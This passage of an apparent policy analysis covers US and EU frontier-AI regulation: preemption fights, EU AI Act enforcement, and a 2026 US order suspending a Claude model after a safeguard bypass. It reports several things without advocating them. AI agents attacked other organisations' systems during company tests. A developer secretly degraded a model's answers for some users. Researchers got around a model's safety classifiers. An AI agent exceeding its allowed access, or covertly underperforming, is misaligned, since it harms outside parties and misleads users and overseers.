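Section 9 of the July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause is aimed at. The June draft had strong protections for employees who report dangers, but the July version has none. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that employees could lose their jobs for reporting an incident through the bill's confidential channel. Americans for Responsible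 Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes the same objection.

On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published a new outline that would change the preemption clause to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could keep or pass more protective laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the outline would also require companies to report more kinds of safety incidents. Developers would have to disclose their use of AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, and submit that use to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

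Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires an audit every year and incident reports within 72 hours, while a state requires an audit every two years and reports within 24 hours. If a court compares the laws as a whole, it might strike down either all of the state law or none of it. If it compares them duty by duty, the state keeps its deadline but loses its audit rule, and companies would follow a mixture of federal and state rules. Trahan has not yet released the full text that might settle this.

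A federal floor also gives the industry much less of what it wanted, because every state could still add duties and the rules could differ from state to state. A state could even pass a bill like SB 1047, which the July version was more likely to prevent.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

On the same day as Trahan's rewrite, Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer says the three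 are still taking advice on the wording.

Maloy's support is evidence that preemption divides Republicans from each other as well as from Democrats. She says she wants Utah and other states to have room to set their own safeguards, and Fiefia had argued for the same thing in Utah. The split among Republicans helps to explain the 99 to 1 vote.

The two proposals now agree on most points, including published plans, incident reports, outside checks, fines and an emergency power. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Companies may support these duties because compliance costs little, because they hope to get preemption in exchange, or because rivals would have to follow them too. Whatever the reason, they probably don't expect the duties to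 slow them down much.

### What a Democratic Congress could pass

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Bills from the current Congress lapse when it ends, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. She would then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even with a majority, Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. Maloy's position makes it plausible that four Republican senators would join them. Overriding a veto would be much harder, and Trump says he will never "stifle" AI. He has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the September accord with six companies.

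Committee politics could also slow legislation in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

The election makes Congress less likely to override state laws, since Democrats opposed that part of the June draft most strongly. It also makes new state laws more likely. Democrats flipped six governorships, which gives them 30, and took full control of six more states. Many of their candidates campaigned on data centres and surveillance, so some of the new laws may have little to do with frontier models.

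The likeliest outcome for 2027 is therefore a few more state laws and no comprehensive federal one. A serious accident could change that quickly.

### Whether the prospect of rules deters investment

Fear of strict rules could make a developer spend less today even if Congress never passes them, as in the earlier example of the company deciding whether to build a data centre. But competition limits this effect for frontier developers. In the example of the two rivals, each gains $10 billion by training a new model, whatever the other does, so adding $15 million of compliance costs for both would not change either's decision.

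The risk of interrupted sales could cost a developer more than complying with the state laws. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, half of it from its newest model. An emergency order that took the model off the market for 135 days would cost it up to $11 billion in revenue, less whatever customers spent on its older models instead. If the chance of such an order were 2% a year, the expected annual loss would be about $220 million, roughly 15 times the estimated cost of complying with the state laws. A company that large could still easily bear that, but lenders might charge a smaller or more indebted one extra for the risk.

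Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their spending plans between January and July 2026, the same months in which SB 53 took effect, Illinois legislators passed their bill, and Obernolte and Trahan published a draft with audits every six months. This is a crude test of whether the prospect of such rules reduces investment, because growth in demand could have hidden any reduction. Federal rules on releasing models might also worry the four companies less than they worry developers, because a data centre can run somebody else's model or an older one.

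The sell-off in the third week of November is harder to interpret, because Trahan's rewrite and the SAFE AI outline both came out that week. JM Financial listed politics among the causes of the sell-off, but it meant local permission to build data centres. Voters' opposition to local data centres probably worries investors more than a federal bill on safety reports, since a county can stop a project outright.

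Rules could also encourage investment. Obernolte says his bill would "provide developers with clear rules of the road", and a hospital or bank might buy AI more readily if an independent auditor had checked the developer. Nobody has measured either effect for frontier models in the United States. The four companies are due to publish their 2027 spending plans in late January, their first since the election, but the fall in share prices will make it hard to isolate the effect of politics.

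## Binding rules in Europe as a comparison

The state laws are new and require little of frontier developers, so their record is a poor guide to the effects of heavier rules. The European Union's AI Act is stricter and carries much larger fines. American companies must follow it for the models they offer in Europe, so it could slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as their European rivals.

### What the AI Act requires

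Since 2 August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every frontier model falls into this group. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), each developer must:

- write technical documentation
- tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for respecting copyright
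- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Releasing a model openly can excuse a developer from some of the paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

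In the EU, as in California, nobody needs permission to release a model, but officials have different powers afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine based on its sales for the full year could exceed $1 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

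### Who signed the code and what enforcement has begun

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code can prove compliance by following it, while others have to prove it some other way.

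Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act.

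The signatures are weak evidence that the companies welcome the rules, since signing may be the easiest way to comply. But three of the leading American laboratories accepted the safety chapter, which suggests they did not expect to lose their lead by doing so.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

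In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had attacked other organisations' computer systems during tests at the two companies. It sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

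Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has so far sent the two companies only requests for information.

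Developers have therefore been subject to the duties for sixteen months but have risked fines for only the last four. A company that expected lax enforcement would have had little reason to change its plans before August 2026.

### Products that companies held back

American companies have withheld AI products from Europe, but the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. European iPhone owners got the features at the end of March 2025, about five months after Americans.

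A month after Apple's announcement, Meta said it would not offer its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training models on users' posts, which falls under the EU's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Musk has likewise blamed the GDPR for limits on the European data that his social network X can use for AI training, according to *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026).

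Both companies made these announcements more than a year before the duties on general-purpose models began. The delays also mainly affected the use of AI in Europe. Apple and Meta still developed the technology and offered it elsewhere, so the cases provide evidence about diffusion but little about the frontier.

Small companies report a wider effect. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they had not. Developers who dislike a rule may exaggerate its effect. Some of these features may also have been ones the rules were meant to stop, such as features that mishandled personal data.

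### Why Europe's smaller AI industry proves little

Europe's lag behind the United States is older than the AI Act. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, named regulation as one of the main causes of the lag in his 2024 report on competitiveness. But by Tomić and Dragičević's figures, the United States already spent 0.82 percentage points more of its national income on research and development than the EU did in 2005. The gap widened gradually to 1.40 points in 2023, with no jump when the GDPR took effect in 2018 or when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

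They also estimate how much of the gap various factors explain, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023:

| Factor | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Less public research spending | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Less integrated market | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The 1.7% for regulation is less informative than it looks, because it comes from a general index of product market regulation that was not designed to measure rules on data or AI. Some of the 51% also reflects regulation, since Europe's capital markets are fragmented partly because each country has its own tax and bankruptcy laws. Public research is part of total research spending, so its large share is partly automatic. The gap has widened steadily since 2005, which is better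 evidence that the AI Act did not cause it.

Access to capital matters especially for AI, which attracts nearly half of the world's venture funding, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). No European company has a cloud business on the scale of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's to pay for frontier training.

European companies also pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, Draghi found. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt data centre, electricity cost about $526 million a year and the site about $6.6 billion a year over five years. Paying two and a half times as much for electricity would raise the total by about 11%. That is a disadvantage, but much too small to explain why Europe has so few frontier developers.

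Counts of models before and after 2024 are no clearer. Stanford's AI Index listed 21 notable models from the EU for 2023 and three from Europe for 2024. The American count also fell, from 61 to 40. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until a year later, so any effect in 2024 must have come from anticipation. The figures for the two years also come from different editions of the index, and a few models more or less would change the European trend. The European fall is large, but these counts do not show what caused it.

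### Early studies of the AI Act

The few attempts to measure the Act's effect start from its proposal in April 2021, because data from after 2024 are still scarce. Tomić and Dragičević count applications to the European Patent Office for core AI methods such as machine learning. Applications by EU organisations in 2021 were 98% above their 2016–2020 average, compared with 79% for American ones. Companies knew only a draft of the Act in 2021, so one year of applications is a very weak test of the final law. Frontier developers also keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

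The number of AI start-ups founded in the EU, however, fell relative to the United States after the proposal, according to Crunchbase records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups. Founders may have feared the new rules, but American venture capital also boomed in 2021, which would have widened the gap even without a European law. If both results are right, the proposal may have discouraged new companies without reducing invention at established ones.

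### What the data-protection law did to apps

There is more data on the GDPR because it has applied since 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%.

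The missing new apps probably matter more than the lost old ones, most of which had few users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, because otherwise higher costs would mainly have prevented the failures. Using a model of the app market based on these results, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to users by about 32%.

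Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the link between the GDPR and the loss of a third of the Play Store's apps. Google began removing outdated apps from the store in 2018, and nearly 117,000 disappeared in a single day almost two months before the law applied. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out that many apps.

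These objections seem strong against the claim about exits but are weaker against the claim about new apps. The number of new apps entering Apple's store also fell by half, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said the law's requirements and costs had led them not to launch an app they had already developed.

The GDPR applies to anyone who handles Europeans' data, so there is no group of unaffected apps to compare with. Entry of new apps had already started to fall before the law took effect in May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but a maturing app market would produce the same pattern. The GDPR probably reduced entry, though by less than half.

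### What size thresholds did in France

French labour law provides a cleaner test, because many of its rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Such a firm must, for example, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, compared firms on either side of the 50-employee threshold and found that the share that innovated dipped sharply just below it.

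Firms near the 50-employee threshold might differ in other ways, so the study also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets. Firms usually innovate more in response, but those just below the threshold, which would have come under the extra rules if they grew, responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 5.4%. That would lower yearly economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The whole loss was in patents for small improvements to existing technology, and more radical inventions did not decline.

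The damage therefore depends on how a rule is written as well as how much it costs. A threshold discourages firms from crossing it, even if the rules above it are affordable. For example, a mid-sized AI developer deciding whether to train a model with just over 10^25 operations could use slightly less computation and avoid the duties for systemic risk. A frontier developer does not have that option, because its models need far more computation to compete.

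### Compliance and training costs

Rules on apps fell on hundreds of thousands of small developers, while the AI Act's heaviest duties fall on a few rich ones.

Andrea Renda and colleagues, in a 2021 study for the Commission, estimated that a company would pay up to €330,000 to set up the quality-management system that the Act requires for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, plus about €71,000 a year to run it. The first-year total is roughly half a million dollars. The estimate does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which include more testing, so the table also includes an assumed figure 40 times as large.

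| Spending on AI | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical start-up with a $2 million product | $0.5 million | 25% |
| Google's Gemini Ultra, about $191 million in computing for training by Stanford's estimate | $0.5 million | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, about $18 billion a year at the pace of early 2026 | $20 million | 0.1% |

Even the larger figure is a very small share of a frontier developer's spending. It would burden a company as much as the French rules only if the company's yearly profits were about $770 million or less, whereas Alphabet made $26 billion in profit in a single quarter.

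This calculation leaves out the risk of a fine. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. A 5% yearly chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $100 million, five times the larger compliance estimate. Anthropic could afford that too, but it may respond by spending longer on tests or by restricting a model in Europe.

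It also leaves out delay. If the Act held back every release by a month, the best public model would score about 1.2 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than it otherwise would, assuming scores rise 14 points a year.

American developers have not visibly slowed down since a binding frontier-specific law began to apply to them. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began. The top score rose by about 13 points a year between October 2023 and the start of the duties, and by about 15 points a year from then until the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the count stops three days earlier, the second figure falls to about 12. As with the repeal of Biden's order, a moderate effect could go undetected within that range.

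### Whether rules can encourage adoption

Rules could also help AI companies find customers. A hospital cannot easily check a model, so it may be more willing to buy from a developer that has to document its models and report accidents. The Commission claims that companies which sign the code will gain trust. Under the Porter hypothesis, a broader version of this idea from economics, well-designed rules lead companies to innovate enough to recover some or all of the cost of compliance. Tomić and Dragičević note that studies give some support to the claim that rules prompt innovation, but that the claim of a net gain remains contested.

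The paper's own evidence comes from patents on privacy technology. After the GDPR, applications by EU organisations grew by 23%, compared with 47% for American organisations. Patents involving several countries, which the paper treats as a sign of quality, grew by 71% for the EU and 44% for the US. The paper concludes that the law discouraged weak patents and left good ones unharmed. This is possible, but the result depends heavily on using international collaboration to measure quality, and it is only a rough measure.

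The evidence from apps is ambiguous too. After the GDPR, new apps had more users on average and apps intruded less on privacy. Users may have trusted apps more, but higher costs could also have raised the average by stopping developers from launching apps with few expected users. The University of Oxford researchers point out that total downloads rose by about 16% in the year to the end of 2018. The number of Android users was growing by about 12% a year at the time, which would explain most of the increase without any gain in trust.

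A better test for frontier models would compare business customers' purchases from companies that signed the code with their purchases from Meta, which sells in the same market but did not sign. Any extra sales would first be a gain in diffusion, and would advance the frontier only if developers spent the money on better models.

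## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a leading model, and Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. The department did this in one evening, without an AI statute. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this appears to be the first time Washington forced a commercial AI product offline. European officials, by comparison, gained the power to fine American developers in August 2026, two years after the AI Act became law. The argument's second premise was that no frontier-specific law holds developers back, but officials can evidently stop a frontier model without one.

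### From launch to recall and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. The American and British governments had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

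Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., software that called either model got an error message pointing to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

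According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Commerce let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. The controls lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 22 days after its launch.

### How dangerous the model was

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, who was by then no longer Trump's AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. On this account, the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

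Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. If that is right, foreign hackers could use other models, including a Chinese one, to get anything the ban kept from them.

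Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce published no evidence for its side, so Anthropic's account is better documented, although most of the documentation comes from Anthropic.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards were enough to justify a recall, applying that standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It reasoned that testers can find such a workaround for any current model.

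The warning is correct if the government's standard was that strict. Sacks described a looser standard, under which a company could avoid a recall by fixing a serious flaw when asked. Commerce's later conduct fits the looser standard better. It allowed Fable 5 back after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, even though other techniques almost certainly exist. But no developer could have known on 12 June which standard applied.

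### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter. Its export-control agency, BIS, can use these letters to privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS had often used them to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

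Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis strained. One regulation that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the ban also applied to a Canadian nurse. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

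When an employer in Chicago gives controlled source code to a Canadian programmer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. To ban her from Fable 5, Commerce had to treat answering her questions as a deemed export too. But she never sees the model's weights, design or code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

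Commerce had two possible replies. The first was that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The regulations weaken this argument because they exempt compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. The second reply, which Rozenshtein raises, was that some answers could themselves be controlled information, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. However, the letter restricted the whole models and did not identify any dangerous answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

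A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The department could therefore send another such letter with no court ruling against it.

### Why Anthropic had nothing to comply with in advance

Most federal rules begin with a published proposal and a comment period. BIS can skip both by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Anthropic says the letter it received did not explain the security concern in any detail, and that the government had so far given only verbal evidence. Commerce had published no test for models to pass, so Anthropic could not have designed Fable 5 to meet the standard or shown afterwards that it did.

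The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, or ask the department to reconsider. Both routes are slow, and in practice Anthropic negotiated.

The order that Trump had signed ten days earlier, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave no protection against an export licence requirement. A White House official later told Mills that the order bars mandatory licensing of new models, but its wording is weaker. The section on frontier models does not "authorize the creation of" a licensing requirement, and another section preserves the powers that departments already have by law, which include requiring export licences.

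### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when it received Lutnick's letter. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply-chain risk. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

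Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. A California judge temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August. The statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that a company enforcing limits in its contract in good faith was not one. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, then upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains.

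The second statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, and that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could in principle use the same reasoning against another supplier.

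Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell contractors which models they may use.

The label has had little visible effect on frontier AI development. The contract was worth about two days of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate, and the company released its best public model three months after Hegseth's determination. The label has mainly affected the spread of AI within the military, which lost a supplier it was already using.

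### Voluntary testing after the directive

The government had a less drastic way to examine new models. National Law Review reports that by May 2026 CAISI was signing voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for risks involving hacking, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. The June order's voluntary framework for early access applies only to "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies through classified tests. Developers can work with officials to choose which trusted partners get these models first.

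The order was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump had been about to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks objected.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first test of how voluntary the new system was. By 25 June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July.

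The White House denied that it had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Mills, adding that decisions about releases belong to the companies. This is legally correct, since nobody ordered OpenAI to wait. But the request became public 13 days after the letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to fear that it would get a letter too if it refused. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

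When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and compute for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the directive.

### What the intervention cost

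For 19 days, users of Fable 5 had to work with older models. At a rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 19 days of progress equals about 0.7 points. The index does not reflect this interruption because it dates a model from its release. At the same rate, ordinary users' 13-day wait between GPT-5.6's preview and its public release equals about 0.5 points.

Some of the harm continued after the ban ended. Anthropic admits that its new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Users also complained of blocked questions on basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. But Anthropic had already restricted Fable 5 at launch by secretly making it give weaker answers to people working on frontier language models. It then apologised and made the restriction visible, but did not remove it. Anthropic's own restriction may have mattered more to outside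 AI researchers than a ban of less than three weeks.

Anthropic probably lost little revenue. Its reported growth implies revenue of about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the suspension cut that by a tenth for 19 days, Anthropic lost about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so the actual loss may be lower.

The ban on foreign employees could have done more damage if it had lasted, because Anthropic uses its own models in research. If three in ten of its researchers were foreign nationals covered by the ban, and working with an older model made them 10% slower, the company would have lost about half a day of research over 18 days. Under a permanent ban, it would have lost 3% of its research every year, not counting the effect of people choosing to work elsewhere. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on model weights would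 make foreign talent very hard to recruit.

Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Opus 5, on 24 July. It is unknown whether the dispute delayed the release. OpenAI is the only rival known to have changed its plans, and it did so at the government's request. There is no clear sign that Google, Meta or xAI changed a release date because of the directive.

Business customers probably had more reason to change their behaviour than developers did. A company might have built Fable 5 into its sales software on 10 June and found the software broken on 12 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every tool that called the models and to check which foreign employees had access to them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that firms might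 use open models they can own, or avoid the newest models. Either choice would slow the adoption of the best American models.

Foreign buyers have the same worry on a larger scale. The administration wants allies to adopt American AI through its export programme, but in June it cut off every foreign user's access to two American models without warning. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that this made the programme's strategy "no longer relevant" to the government's own decision-makers. That seems too strong, since the programme continued, but a buyer choosing between American and Chinese systems now has to consider the risk of suddenly losing access.

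### A clear statute or occasional discretion

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic largely agrees. Only days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

A published standard for judging bypasses might have shortened the June dispute. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on how much it adds to existing tools, and officials would have had to explain why they still wanted a recall. If the government was right, Anthropic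 would have had a clear reason to act before the letter came.

Court review alone would have helped much less. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic had a statute with a written definition and judges willing to hear its challenge, yet the appeals court ruled 206 days after Hegseth's determination, by which time a frontier model may be out of date.

The opposite view is that government discretion, if rarely used, delays releases less than rules that apply to everyone. The table assumes that American developers release 12 frontier models a year, and compares a licence that delays each release by 30 days with what happened in June and July 2026. The last row also assumes that fear of a recall makes every developer spend another two weeks on testing.

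| Policy | Releases affected | Days lost on each | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with a 30-day wait | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Discretion, as in June and July 2026 | 2 | 19 and 13 | 32 |
| Discretion, with two weeks' extra testing | 12 | 14, plus the 32 days above | 200 |

On these assumptions, discretion is less burdensome than a licence unless it makes developers add more than about 27 days to every release. The table somewhat understates the burden of discretion, because withdrawing a model that customers already use does more harm than delaying one they have never had. It also overstates the burden of a licence, since a review could overlap with tests that developers already run.

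The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* expects discretionary interventions like this one to become more frequent as models grow more powerful. Officials had already intervened at a second company within two weeks of the first.

Congress could also pass a law that doesn't require a licence. Companies could release models freely, but officials would have the power to stop a model, subject to a published test, a time limit and a right of appeal. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Like official discretion, such a law would leave most releases alone, but developers would know what could get a model recalled. It would help only if it replaced the export-control route, because otherwise Commerce could still send a letter to a developer that had met the new test.

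## The laboratories' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work in 2026 without a government order. These pauses test the argument's first premise, that private incentives drive progress at the frontier, because leading developers chose to slow down. They also raise a worry that the argument leaves out. If a company would lose too much to competitors by slowing down alone, frontier AI may improve faster than its own developers think safe unless the government acts.

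### What OpenAI stopped

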